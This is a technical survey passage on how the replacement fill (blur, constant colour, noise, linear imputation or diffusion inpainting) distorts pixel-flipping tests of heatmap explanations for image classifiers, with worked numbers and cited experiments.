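Colour probably matters for telling bird species apart. Zhang and colleagues tested heatmaps for birds and dogs by replacing 1.8% of the pixels per step with a "highly blurred version", a description that doesn't include $\sigma$ or the kernel size. One pair they discuss is the Laysan albatross, which has a white head and body, and the frigatebird, which is mostly black. A strong blur would largely preserve that colour difference.

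In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) measure how much a prediction depends on a concept, such as a smile, by hiding the part of the photograph that shows it. One of their seven fills turns every hue into its opposite but leaves edges and texture in place. Comparing its effect with that of blur could show whether a network relies on colour or on detail, though inverting hue doesn't change black, white or grey.

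The type of heatmap may also matter. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies the high-frequency part of a network's response, meaning the part that varies rapidly as pixel values change. If that part corresponds to fine detail in the picture, gradient heatmaps mark what blur removes. This link is only a conjecture, because the theorem's frequencies don't measure how fine a pattern is.

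Blur integrated gradients, a version of integrated gradients by Xu and colleagues whose path runs from a blurred picture to the sharp one, provides more direct evidence. In Martino and Tschiatschek's blur-based tests, it beat the nine other existing methods on both insertion and deletion. On ResNet-18, it scored 0.563 on insertion, compared with 0.415 for ordinary integrated gradients, and 0.096 on deletion, compared with 0.178. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that the method may benefit from using the same kind of change as the test. It could also be a better method, and repeating the test with another fill would help distinguish between these explanations.

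*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) also says that edge-heavy heatmaps have an advantage in MoRF order. This evidence is weaker because the test used a different fill and those heatmaps led by only about 0.001 to 0.003.

Regions that matter under blur often matter under other fills too. Fong and Vedaldi learned masks using blur, then applied simplified versions to 5,000 ImageNet pictures with constant, noise and blur fills. The score fell quickly with all three. This shows that the masks covered important regions, but not whether they missed others.

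*Learn to Rank* averages each of its scores over black, mean-colour and blurred fills. This reduces the bias from any one fill, but it also hides how much the score varies between them.

### Blurring the picture or only the region

Most tests blur the whole picture once and copy the blurred pixels into each region they replace, so the new pixels are partly averaged from pixels outside the region. At the center of a 16 × 16 patch, a blur with $\sigma = 10$ takes only 33% of its weight from the patch itself, compared with 79% for a 32 × 32 patch.

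If a straight border separates a brown dog from a green lawn, a blurred lawn pixel takes 31% of its colour from the dog at 5 pixels from the border, 16% at 10 pixels and 2% at 20 pixels. Replacing a patch of lawn next to the dog with its blurred version therefore adds a faint brown area. Replacing a patch of the dog adds some green, which removes more of the dog's colour than blurring using only the patch's own pixels would. Tokas and colleagues blur the whole picture with $\sigma = 20$ and acknowledge that content leaks across the border and that the region's average colour largely survives.

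The alternative is to average only over pixels inside the region. This prevents outside content from leaking in but keeps more of the region's own content. If the region is small compared with $\sigma$, all its pixels get nearly equal weight, so each takes on roughly the region's mean colour. Filling regions with their mean colour changed predictions least in Sokol and Flach's tests.

The two versions differ most when a region follows an object's outline. If a uniformly black object is on a white background, blurring only within the object changes nothing. Blurring the whole picture turns the pixels just inside the outline mid-grey, which halves the brightness step at the border but doesn't remove it.

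The blur can also leave too much behind for a precise heatmap to score well. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested networks that classify wafer maps, which show where the defective chips lie on a silicon disc. When they set removed pixels to zero, the value of the empty background, a small vision transformer had a deletion score of 0.211, and three other networks scored between 0.432 and 0.525. The transformer's heatmap traced how attention passes information from the patches to the output, while the other three networks were explained with Grad-CAM. Using a blur of $\sigma = 3$ instead of zeros reversed the order of the scores.

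This may be because the blurred pixels still carry defect evidence from their neighbours. If so, blurring the pixels marked by a sparse heatmap, which covers only the defect, removes little evidence at first, while using a broad heatmap blurs the surroundings as well. Blurring also produces values between "working" and "defective", which the original maps don't contain, so it is not obviously more natural here than filling with zeros.

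### Blurring the same pixels repeatedly

Blurring a picture with $\sigma_1$ and then with $\sigma_2$ is equivalent to blurring it once with $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$. Two blurs with $\sigma = 10$ are equivalent to one with $\sigma = 14.1$, and a 32-pixel pattern keeps 15% of its original contrast after the first blur and 2% after the second. A hundred blurs of a whole picture with $\sigma = 3$ are equivalent to one with $\sigma = 30$.

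Replacements accumulate in pixel flipping, so if the program blurs the altered picture again at each step, later regions take their colours from neighbours that are already blurred. The final picture then depends on the order of replacement, and the MoRF and LeRF curves can end at different scores. Martino and Tschiatschek avoid this problem by copying every region from one blurred version of the original.

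### Kernel size and picture size

A Gaussian curve never reaches zero, so software cuts it off at a chosen kernel size. A kernel that extends $3\sigma$ in each direction loses almost nothing. For $\sigma = 10$, that kernel is 61 × 61 pixels. A smaller kernel blurs less than its stated $\sigma$ suggests. The table gives the effective $\sigma$ (the standard deviation of the remaining weights along one axis) and the contrast left in three patterns.

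| Kernel | Effective σ | 8-pixel pattern | 16-pixel pattern | 32-pixel pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 10, 61 pixels wide or more | about 10 | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| σ = 10, 21 pixels wide | 5.6 | 8% | −11% | 50% |
| σ = 5, 11 pixels wide | 2.9 | −12% | 47% | 84% |
| σ = 3, 15 pixels wide | 2.9 | 5% | 52% | 85% |
| Plain average, 23 pixels wide | 6.6 | 4% | −22% | 34% |

Cutting the kernel for $\sigma = 10$ to 21 pixels leaves half the contrast of a 32-pixel pattern instead of 15%. *Poly-CAM* uses $\sigma = 5$ with an 11 × 11 kernel. Martino and Tschiatschek use $\sigma = 3$ with a 15 × 15 kernel for a test that also accounts for the size of the heatmap's scores. The stated $\sigma$ in *Poly-CAM* is two thirds larger, but its kernel cuts off more of the Gaussian, so the effective values are almost equal.

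Negative percentages mean that light and dark have swapped places. A plain average can cause this, and so can a Gaussian that the software cuts off early, but a full Gaussian never does. For their main insertion and deletion tests, Martino and Tschiatschek use a plain average over a window about a tenth of the picture's width (23 pixels for a 224-pixel picture). In a 16-pixel pattern, this makes the dark stripes lighter than the light ones and leaves 22% of the original contrast. The guarantee that blurring adds no new peaks therefore doesn't apply to this fill.

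The effect of a given $\sigma$ also depends on the size of the picture. With $\sigma = 10$, the pattern that keeps half its contrast has a period about a quarter the width of a 224-pixel picture, but only a tenth the width of a 512-pixel one. The wafer maps are only 64 pixels wide, so blurring them with $\sigma = 3$ corresponds to $\sigma = 10.5$ at 224 pixels.

Shrinking an image after blurring it also reduces the blur's $\sigma$ in pixels. If a tester blurs a 2,240-pixel photograph with $\sigma = 10$ and then shrinks it to 224 pixels for the network, the effective $\sigma$ is only 1.

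### Noise, then blur

Tokas and colleagues also offer a fill designed to contain none of the region's original content. They make it by blurring random noise, which doesn't depend on the picture, with $\sigma = 20$. They intend the result to look as smooth as an ordinary blurred patch.

With the settings they describe, however, the fill is an almost uniform, nearly black patch. The noise has a mean of 0 and a spread of 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. About half the values are negative and are clipped to 0, which raises the average to about 8 and reduces the spread to about 12. A blur with standard deviation $\sigma$ divides the spread of independent noise by $2\sqrt{\pi}\,\sigma$, or about 71 for $\sigma = 20$, so the remaining spread is less than 0.2. The patch therefore has much the same drawbacks as a black fill, including a hard edge in any bright part of the picture.

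A brighter average would make the patch less conspicuous in many photographs, but the patch would still have no visible texture. Even noise that covers the full range from 0 to 255 has a spread of only about 1 after a blur with $\sigma = 20$, and about 7 with $\sigma = 3$. A tester could stretch the contrast after blurring to produce soft blotches, but the network might then respond to shapes that weren't in the original picture.

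## How can a blurred patch that resembles sky, water or cloth distort the test?

Blurring can add evidence to a picture as well as leave some in place. A blurred patch is smooth, and smooth surfaces are typical of some classes. Bach and colleagues raised this problem in an appendix to *Analyzing Classifiers*, where they needed a way to test heatmaps on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs with 20 classes of everyday objects and animals.

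They argue that blurring an area may erase structure that the classifier needs to recognise the object. The smooth patch left behind may also resemble sky, water or cloth and push the classifier toward some class, possibly the correct one. They expect this to interfere with the test for aeroplanes, boats and people, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky, boats on water and people in clothes. Blurring part of an aeroplane, for example, may remove a piece of wing and add what looks like sky. They add that random colours have the opposite fault, because the sharp edges they create can affect classes with strong outlines.

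Bach and colleagues argued this without running a blur test on aeroplanes, boats or people, and they used the argument to justify a test that replaces no pixels. They did show that one of their classifiers relied on water and sky.

### A classifier that recognised boats by the water

That classifier used Fisher vectors, a technique that was common before neural networks replaced it. It starts from SIFT descriptors, short lists of numbers that record how strongly and in which directions brightness changes within a small patch. A photograph in the dataset has about 69,000 descriptors on average, taken from overlapping patches. The Fisher vector condenses these descriptors into one long list by averaging how they differ from a vocabulary of typical patches, and a linear classifier turns that list into a score for each class. The average does not depend on where a patch lies, so a wide stretch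 of water can contribute more than the boat on it.

Standard SIFT descriptors also don't encode colour, so a blurred patch of a red bus and a patch of clear sky can have similar descriptors. This makes the argument especially strong for classifiers that use them. A neural network that uses colour can distinguish the two patches, but a blurred grey aeroplane may still resemble a grey cloud.

For the class "boat", the Fisher-vector heatmaps put most of the relevance on the water below the boat. Averaged over many pictures, the relevance lay near the bottom, where the water usually is. A neural network trained for the same task had heatmaps centred on the boat. The two models' average precision for boats was 70.9% and 77.2%, which revealed little of this difference. Bach and colleagues expect the Fisher-vector model to do much worse on boats out of the water, though they didn't test this.

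They also divided the average heatmap score outside the box around each object by the average score inside it. A high ratio means that the model relies heavily on the surroundings. For the Fisher-vector model, the ratio was particularly high for boats and aeroplanes, which they attribute to water and sky. For the neural network, aeroplanes had one of the lowest ratios. The measure is imprecise for aeroplanes, because the box around a plane climbing at an angle also contains a lot of sky, but they used the same boxes for both models.

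Blurring an aeroplane may therefore have misled the Fisher-vector model more than the network. All of this evidence comes from layer-wise relevance propagation heatmaps, so it depends on those heatmaps being accurate.

### When the patch supports the correct class

Suppose a classifier adds up the evidence for "aeroplane". The aeroplane contributes 3 points and the surrounding sky contributes 1, for a score of 4. (The scores in this example and the next are invented.) Covering the aeroplane with a neutral fill removes its 3 points and leaves 1. If blurring turns the aeroplane into what looks like more sky, it removes the same 3 points, but the apparent sky adds 0.8, leaving 1.8. The score then falls by 2.2 instead of 3, although none of the aeroplane is left in either case.

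Some parts of an object blur into sky more easily than others, so regions gain different amounts. If they all gained the same amount, the only effect would be to make every heatmap look worse. When a tester blurs the whole picture with $\sigma = 10$ and copies the result into each region, the centre of a wing 6 pixels thick takes 76% of its colour from the surrounding sky, while the centre of a tail fin 40 pixels wide and high takes only 9% from outside the fin.

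Suppose the wings contribute 1.7 of the 3 points and a red tail contributes 1.3. Blurring the wings adds 0.8 points of sky evidence, and blurring the tail adds none.

| Regions replaced | Neutral fill, wings first | Neutral fill, tail first | Blur, wings first | Blur, tail first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| AOPC | 1.57 | 1.43 | 1.03 | 1.17 |

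The heatmap that correctly ranks the wings first wins with the neutral fill but loses with blur.

A patch can also count against the correct class. In one photograph of a sheep, the Fisher-vector heatmap gave a human face a negative value, so the face lowered the score for "sheep". If a classifier has learned that clothes go with people rather than sheep, a blurred patch that resembles cloth could also lower the "sheep" score, making the measured drop too large.

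### When the patch supports a rival class

Most single-label classifiers convert their raw scores $z_c$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

The class probabilities add up to 1, so one class can lose probability because another gains. Suppose that a picture of a bird among reeds has a raw score of 3 for "bird" and 1 for "boat", and that no other class matters. The probability of "bird" is 0.88. The tester blurs the reeds into a smooth grey-green area that resembles water, and the score for "boat" rises to 2.5. The probability of "bird" falls to 0.62, although the bird is untouched and its raw score is still 3. This fall of 0.26 counts in favour of a heatmap that wrongly ranked the reeds first.

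A smooth patch might raise a model's score for the ImageNet classes "lakeside", "seashore", "velvet" or "handkerchief", even though ImageNet has no class for sky or water itself.

Softmax also limits the distortion when the patch supports the correct class. A blurred patch that resembles sky inflates the probability of "aeroplane" only if it supports that class more than competing classes such as "bird".

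A PASCAL VOC picture can contain several kinds of object, so Bach and colleagues trained their network to score each class separately, using a hinge loss that penalises a score on the wrong side of a threshold or too close to it. A score of 3 for "bird" therefore stays at 3 whether "boat" scores 1 or 2.5. A blurred patch can distort the test only by changing the "bird" score itself.

The same is true if the tester records the raw scores of a softmax network, as Samek and colleagues did for SUN397. But if the tester counts how often the top class changes, the scores of rival classes matter again. A blurred patch that raises the score for "boat" to 3.2 changes the top class even though the score for "bird" stays the same.

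### Replacing descriptors instead of pixels

Bach and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing SIFT descriptors instead of pixels. They sampled the replacements at random from a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the descriptors in the training pictures as a set of bell-shaped clusters. The Fisher vector already uses this model as its vocabulary of typical patches, and each sample from it is a new, plausible descriptor.

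Let $L$ be the set of descriptors in a picture and $\Psi(l)$ the contribution of descriptor $l$. The procedure, which they call local feature resampling, works as follows:

1. Compute the Fisher vector $x$ as the average of all the contributions.
2. Take the next descriptor $l'$ in the heatmap's order.
3. Draw a replacement $l_\lambda$ from the mixture model.
4. Update the average:

$$x \leftarrow x + \frac{1}{|L|}\Psi(l_\lambda) - \frac{1}{|L|}\Psi(l')$$

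They replaced the first 10,000 descriptors in batches of 100 and recorded the class score after each batch. In a picture with 69,000 descriptors, this replaces 14.5% of them, close to the 15.7% of pixels that Samek and colleagues replace. But the number of descriptors ranges from about 15,000 to 100,000, so 10,000 is two thirds of the descriptors in some pictures and a tenth in others. They ran the test five times for each of 5,774 correct detections, giving 28,870 traces. A picture with two correctly detected classes counts as two detections.

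The formulas for the Fisher vector show why this replacement is more neutral than blur. One part of $\Psi(l)$ records how strongly the descriptor belongs to each cluster $k$:

$$\frac{\gamma_k(l) - \pi_k}{\sqrt{\pi_k}}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of all descriptors, and $\gamma_k(l)$ is the probability that descriptor $l$ belongs to the cluster. For descriptors drawn from the mixture, the average of $\gamma_k(l)$ is $\pi_k$, so the average contribution is zero. The same holds for the other parts of $\Psi(l)$, which record distances from the cluster's centre and the spread around it.

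Suppose smooth patches form a cluster with a share of 0.1. A descriptor from a blurred region almost certainly belongs to that cluster and contributes about 2.85 each time, so blurring a large region adds a lot of evidence for smoothness. A randomly drawn descriptor contributes 2.85 in a tenth of cases and −0.32 in the rest, which averages to zero. This balance holds only before the last step, in which the classifier takes square roots of the values and rescales the vector to a fixed length.

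In this test, replacing regions in the heatmap's order lowered the score faster than replacing them in a random order. Bach and colleagues used the results to choose among several ways of computing Fisher-vector heatmaps.

The method doesn't transfer directly to networks that take pixels as input. A Fisher vector is an average over an unordered set, so the tester can swap one term without affecting the others. In a convolutional network, early layers produce features at fixed positions, and later layers combine neighbouring ones. Like random pixels, features drawn independently and placed side by side would form combinations that never occur in photographs.

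The swapped descriptors can also be inconsistent, since neighbouring patches share pixels and no picture may match the new set. Bach and colleagues assume that the descriptors are independent, which is a reasonable simplification for a classifier that ignores position because the inconsistency can't affect its score.

### Agents that mistook the blur for their target

The most direct report of a model mistaking a blurred patch for an object comes from research on simulated robots. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success) to train agents to move a robot arm to a randomly placed red target. The agents received 64 × 64 pixel camera images and, in some versions, readings from the arm's joints.

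To make heatmaps, Dai and colleagues first used a method from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017). It blends a Gaussian blur with $\sigma = 3$ into the picture around one point at a time and measures how much the agent's output changes. The Atari paper interprets the blur as adding "spatial uncertainty" about that area. The blur was meant to improve on a grey square, which an agent might mistake for part of a grey object.

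But some of the robot agents mistook the blurred spot for the target. A heatmap made this way can mark an empty piece of table as important because blurring it creates a false target. Dai and colleagues regard this as a failure of the heatmap method, not necessarily of the agents.

They replaced the blur with a circular patch, 5 pixels in radius, taken from the average of many camera frames. The patch shows roughly what the agent would normally see at that spot. This works because the camera is fixed, so the background stays in place while the target, which appears somewhere different each time, nearly vanishes from the average. Averaging unrelated photographs gives little more than the mean colour at each location.

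It is uncertain how far this applies to photographs. Dai and colleagues don't report how many agents were affected or measure the size of the effect. Their small networks had two convolutional layers and had learned to find one simple object, whereas an ImageNet classifier has learned much finer distinctions. Some of their networks were easily fooled even without blur. One group of agents reached the target 99.5% of the time, but only about 28% when a yellow ball of the same size was also present.

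The flood-detection network that identified Gaussian noise as water also failed to detect real water reliably in those trials. Schlegel and Hänsch point out that replacing a region destroys one signal and creates another, but they did not test blur as a fill.

### Do image classifiers treat smooth surfaces as evidence?

A network can recognize an object from its texture alone, without an outline. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) gave a ResNet-50 a close-up of elephant skin, which it classified as "Indian elephant" with 81.4% confidence. When they combined the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant, "Indian elephant" was still the top class, at 63.9%. They concluded that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture far more than on shape. Such a network might therefore classify a smooth, blurred patch as a lake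 or a piece of velvet.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute that conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They object that the mixed pictures keep the second object's colours and parts of its outline as well as its texture. The texture also covers the background, which gives it extra weight.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 broad categories and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. They suppressed texture with an edge-preserving smoothing filter, and disrupted local shape, such as the outlines of an object's parts, by cutting each picture into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces.

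| Classifier | Accuracy kept after smoothing | Accuracy kept after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 61.8% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 92.1% | 63.6% |
| Vision transformer trained on pictures with captions (CLIP) | 94.9% | 75.8% |
| Humans | 97.9% | 76.3% |

Removing surface detail reduced the networks' performance much less than removing local shapes did. This weakens the idea that a network will mistake any smoothed object for sky or cloth. But the filter that removed the detail kept the outlines, which a strong Gaussian blur also removes. By the measures that Burgert and colleagues used, a Gaussian blur with $\sigma = 2$ preserved 66% of the shape information, compared with 80% for their filter. With $\sigma = 10$, little of the local shape would remain.

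The experiment also doesn't show which classes score higher after smoothing. Its 16 categories are all objects or animals, such as boats, bottles and bears, with no landscapes or fabrics. A network could recognise most smoothed boats and still give "lakeside" a higher score than it did before smoothing.

The risk probably varies with the type of image. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on aerial photographs, and these relied on texture more than networks trained on everyday or medical pictures did. Fields and residential areas have characteristic patterns but no fixed outline, so a blurred patch of either could easily pass for water or bare ground.

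The type of network is a poor predictor of the risk. According to Burgert and colleagues, *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) traces texture bias mainly to how networks are trained. The two ResNet-50s in the table have the same design, yet shuffling harmed one much more than the other.

### Can blur add evidence without adding structure?

Gaussian blur is mathematically guaranteed never to make a local peak brighter or a local dip darker, which seems to rule out creating false sky, water or cloth. Xu and colleagues use this guarantee, from scale-space theory, to argue for blur in explanations. They reason that if a change only destroys information, a fall in the score shows that the information was important. If it creates features, the score may have changed because the classifier now detects a different object.

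The guarantee is sound, but it applies to the pattern of brightness in the picture, and a classifier can treat the lack of a pattern as evidence. Suppose that a classifier's score for water is

$$w = 3 - 10C,$$

where $C$ is the contrast within a patch. A patch of reeds with a contrast of 0.20 scores 1. Blurring reduces the contrast to 0.05, and the score rises to 2.5, the same rise that "boat" had in the softmax example. The blur has created no new peak or dip, but the classifier has more evidence for water than before.

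Xu and colleagues saw predictions move in this direction. When they gradually sharpened 50 blurred pictures of lemons, the most common prediction just before "lemon" was "ping-pong ball", which is also round but smoother. When the lemons emerged from noise instead, it was "jackfruit", which is bumpy.

They also blurred a violin recording's spectrogram, an image of its frequencies over time. As the blur increased, the network's main prediction changed from violin to synthesiser, then to singing bowl, sine wave and finally silence. This network can assign several labels to the same sound, so a lower score for "violin" didn't automatically raise the score for "singing bowl".

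Xu and colleagues take this sequence as a sign that blur is a natural change, because synthesisers and singing bowls do sound smoother than violins. That is fair if the aim is to keep the inputs realistic. But blur may distort a test of heatmaps, because the blurred input resembled other classes instead of becoming neutral.

The guarantee also does not cover a blur that varies from pixel to pixel, as in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, or the patches pasted in during pixel flipping.

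### Checking a classifier for the effect

A tester can check for the problem before using blur. One check is to blur random regions and see which classes rise. It works best on pictures with marked objects, because the tester can then blur only the background and leave the evidence for the correct class intact. For each class $c$, the tester computes

$$G_c = \langle \Delta z_c \rangle - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \langle \Delta z_k \rangle,$$

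where $\Delta z_c$ is the change in the raw score, the angle brackets stand for an average over pictures, and $N$ is the number of classes. Subtracting the mean removes any change that all classes share, which has no effect on softmax probabilities. For independent class scores, the first term alone is enough.

Probabilities are less useful here because they add up to 1, so when the correct class's probability falls, others have to rise, whatever the reason. If "lakeside" or "velvet" ranks near the top of the $G_c$ values, the blurred patches are probably supporting rival classes.

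Repeating the check on the same regions with a constant colour helps to identify why a class's score rises. If the score rises with both fills, the cause may be the interruption of the picture, as in the class shifts that Jain and colleagues measured. If it rises only with blur, the class is more likely to be one that a smooth patch resembles.

To find out whether blur supports the correct class, the tester covers each object completely, once with blur and once with a constant colour, and compares the remaining scores. A higher score with blur doesn't by itself show that the patch resembles sky or water, because blur also preserves part of the object's own content.

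Cars and bicycles can serve as a reference because Bach and colleagues found that their Fisher-vector model made little use of the surroundings for these classes. Suppose that blur leaves 0.8 points more than the constant colour for aeroplanes and boats, but only 0.2 more for cars and bicycles. The extra 0.6 would suggest that the blurred patch is acting as sky or water. Another possible explanation is that aeroplanes keep more of their own content under blur than bicycles do, because they have larger smooth surfaces. Filling the outline with a blurred patch of similar colour from an unrelated picture would avoid this problem, because that patch contains no aeroplane.

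Another check is to blur whole pictures and record what the classifier predicts. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, did this with three networks, using Gaussian blurs of up to $\sigma = 40$ on greyscale pictures 256 pixels wide. They also tested eleven other distortions. Each of the 16 categories had the same number of pictures, so if a classifier favoured no category, its answers would have an entropy of 4 bits, the maximum.

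As the distortions grew stronger, the networks classified more of the pictures into a few categories, which lowered the entropy of their answers, while people's answers stayed roughly balanced. Those few categories changed with the distortion. For example, ResNet-152 classified almost every picture with strong noise as "bottle", but pictures with another distortion as "dog" or "bird".

*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), an earlier study of the same kind, also found that different networks usually favoured different categories. These preferences didn't reflect how common each category was in the training pictures, so a tester can't predict them from the dataset and needs to check each combination of classifier and fill separately.

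A network could be unsure about every blurred picture and still favour the same class each time, so the tester should look at the answers across many pictures as well as the confidence in each one. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016) found that networks are often wrong about blurred pictures but also less confident. Even so, a network could give "lakeside" a probability of 20% for every blurred picture and spread the rest thinly over the other classes. In the same study, briefly retraining the networks on a mixture of sharp and blurred pictures largely removed the loss of accuracy, but a tester who does this is no longer testing the original classifier.

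Wholly blurred pictures can't reveal effects that depend on sharp surroundings, though. For example, the same smooth grey patch may look like sky above a roof, water below a hull or cloth below a face.

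## Can the fill be made realistic, or avoided altogether?

A patch of constant colour, noise or blur can cause a classifier to detect something that was never in the picture. Testers have tried to avoid this by filling the region realistically, training the classifier on pictures with missing regions, or leaving the region out of the network's calculations.

### Inpainting from the surrounding pixels

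A classical inpainting algorithm, which Alexandru Telea published in 2004, fills a gap by working inwards from its edge and needs no training. To fill pixel $p$, it takes the known pixels $q$ within a small radius and computes

$$I(p) = \frac{\sum_q w(p,q)\left[I(q) + \nabla I(q)\cdot(p-q)\right]}{\sum_q w(p,q)},$$

where $I(q)$ is the brightness at $q$ and $\nabla I(q)$ is how fast the brightness changes there. The bracket gives the value that $p$ would have if the picture kept changing at the same rate. The weights $w$ favour pixels that are close to $p$ and lie in the direction from which the fill advances. Each filled pixel then counts as known.

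Unlike blur, this fill uses no pixels from inside the gap, so none of the region's content remains. But it extends only colours and short stretches of edge into the gap, so a wide gap becomes a smooth patch, and an aeroplane surrounded by sky is still replaced by something like sky.

### ROAD's noisy linear imputation

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, introduced a simpler fill as part of a test called ROAD (remove and debias). It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

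$$x_p = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{q \in D_p} x_q + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{q \in E_p} x_q$$

Here $D_p$ contains the four direct neighbours of pixel $p$ (above, below, left and right), and $E_p$ contains the four diagonal ones.

If the four direct neighbours are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 and the diagonal neighbours are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the missing pixel becomes 0.63. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, their equations share unknowns, and the program solves them together. It then adds a little random noise ($\sigma = 0.1$) so that a network can't learn to recognise exact averages.

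Before noise is added, every filled value lies between those of the darkest and brightest known pixels around the gap, so the fill can't create a new bright or dark spot. Like blur, the fill hardly alters a region where the brightness changes steadily.

### How a mask can reveal the class

Rong and colleagues chose this fill because it makes the replaced pixels harder to find. A sunglasses-shaped grey area can reveal the sunglasses it covers, and they describe such leaks with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures in bits how much knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. For the class $C$, the mask $M$ and the altered picture $x'$,

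$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\,|\,M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\,|\,x').$$

The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask alone. The third is the class information the mask would still add once the altered picture is known. If the fill makes the mask obvious, the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

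Rong and colleagues describe two classes that differ only in whether an object is on the left or the right. Suppose both are equally common, and a correct heatmap leads the tester to cover the whole object. The remaining pixels contain no information about the class. With a grey fill, the terms add up to 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, because the position of the grey box reveals the class. A network trained on such pictures would classify them all correctly, so the correct heatmap would get the worst possible score. With an undetectable fill, the terms add up to 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

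They measured the leak by training a ResNet-18 to predict CIFAR-10 classes from the masks alone. For one heatmap method, this network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full pictures. The leak matters most when the tester retrains the classifier, because the new network can learn which mask patterns go with which classes, while a network that has never seen such masks can only react to outlines it has already learned.

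They then trained a small network with three convolutional layers to predict whether each pixel was original or filled. It was almost never wrong with a constant fill and made many more mistakes with the linear fill, though fewer than if the fill had been undetectable. But this check filled randomly chosen pixels, most of which still have original neighbours when few pixels are missing. Larger solid gaps are easier to spot. In tissue images, areas filled this way look noticeably blurry, according to Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024) in *IBO*.

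### How much does a better fill help?

Rong and colleagues also tried a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce fills that a second network can't distinguish from real pixels. The table gives the percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after they replaced the pixels that a smoothed version of integrated gradients ranked highest. "Retrained" means they trained a new network on pictures altered in the same way.

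| Pixels replaced | Constant | Constant, retrained | Linear | Linear, retrained | GAN | GAN, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.1 | 74.9 | 67.7 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 74.8 |
| 50% | 14.7 | 75.0 | 45.6 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 70.7 |
| 90% | 10.9 | 65.2 | 24.6 | 60.4 | 25.5 | 59.4 |

The difference between the original and the retrained network roughly shows how much an unfamiliar input contributes to the fall. With 10% of the pixels replaced, the difference is 31 points for the constant fill and 2 for the linear fill. At 90%, it is 36 points for the linear fill and 34 for the GAN, so a better fill solves much of the problem when few pixels are replaced but little of it when most are. The estimate is rough because the retrained network can also learn from the mask or use evidence that the original ignored.

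With the linear fill, retraining hardly changed the ranking of the eight heatmap methods. The rank correlation between results with and without retraining was 0.84 in MoRF order and 0.94 in LeRF order, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 with a constant fill. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. On Food-101, a set of larger food photographs, the results with and without retraining still agreed closely. But without retraining, the MoRF and LeRF rankings were slightly less consistent with each other under the linear fill than under a constant fill.

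The linear fill is still in use. *What Pixels Are Enough?* applies it to vision transformers, replacing between 10% and 90% of the pixels. This range includes the percentages at which the CIFAR-10 results were worst.

### Diffusion inpainting

A diffusion model can paint texture and whole objects, which neither Telea's algorithm nor the linear fill can do. It is a network that has learned to remove noise from images, and it creates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step. Afshar and colleagues use a method called RePaint to make such a model fill gaps. Each step works as follows:

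1. Take the known pixels from the original picture and add as much noise as belongs to this stage.
2. Take the missing pixels from the model's partly cleaned picture.
3. Join the two. Each pixel becomes $mk + (1-m)u$, where $k$ is its value from step 1, $u$ is its value from step 2, and $m$ is 1 for known pixels and 0 for missing ones.
4. Add some noise back and repeat, so that the new content can adapt to its surroundings.

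The filled image looks natural, but the model that fills the region may paint the missing object again. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog with its snout removed. The rest of the dog is visible, so the most likely completion is another snout.

Suppose the classifier scores the dog at 0.90 with a snout and 0.30 without one. If the generator paints a new snout in 80% of its attempts, the average score is 0.78. The measured fall is then 0.12 instead of 0.60, so a heatmap that correctly ranked the snout first gets little credit. A faithful heatmap has to show what this classifier uses. Someone studying the pictures could reasonably define importance by how much information the snout adds, which is little if the rest of the dog implies it.

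A generator can also add features that were not in the original image. Rong and colleagues found that their GAN added new patterns to a dog's body and produced artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing.

### Painting healthy tissue

In medical imaging, training the generator only on healthy tissue can keep it from repainting the object. Afshar and colleagues did this with a diffusion model when they tested heatmaps for a classifier that detects breast cancer cells in lymph node tissue. The training images contained no tumours, so the model was unlikely to generate one.

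They checked how natural the fills looked using LPIPS, which compares two images by their features in a neural network. After the first of four replacement steps, the difference from the original was 0.038 for diffusion, 0.070 for blur, 0.078 for ROAD's fill and 0.111 for black. This is weak evidence that the diffusion fill works, because the comparison is with the original tumour image, so a fill that changed nothing would get a perfect score of zero.

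The tumour probability also fell less with diffusion. For the best heatmap method, the area under the curve was 0.534 with diffusion and 0.379 with ROAD's fill. The curves can't show whether this is because the other fills lowered the probability artificially or because the diffusion fill left or recreated some signs of the tumour.
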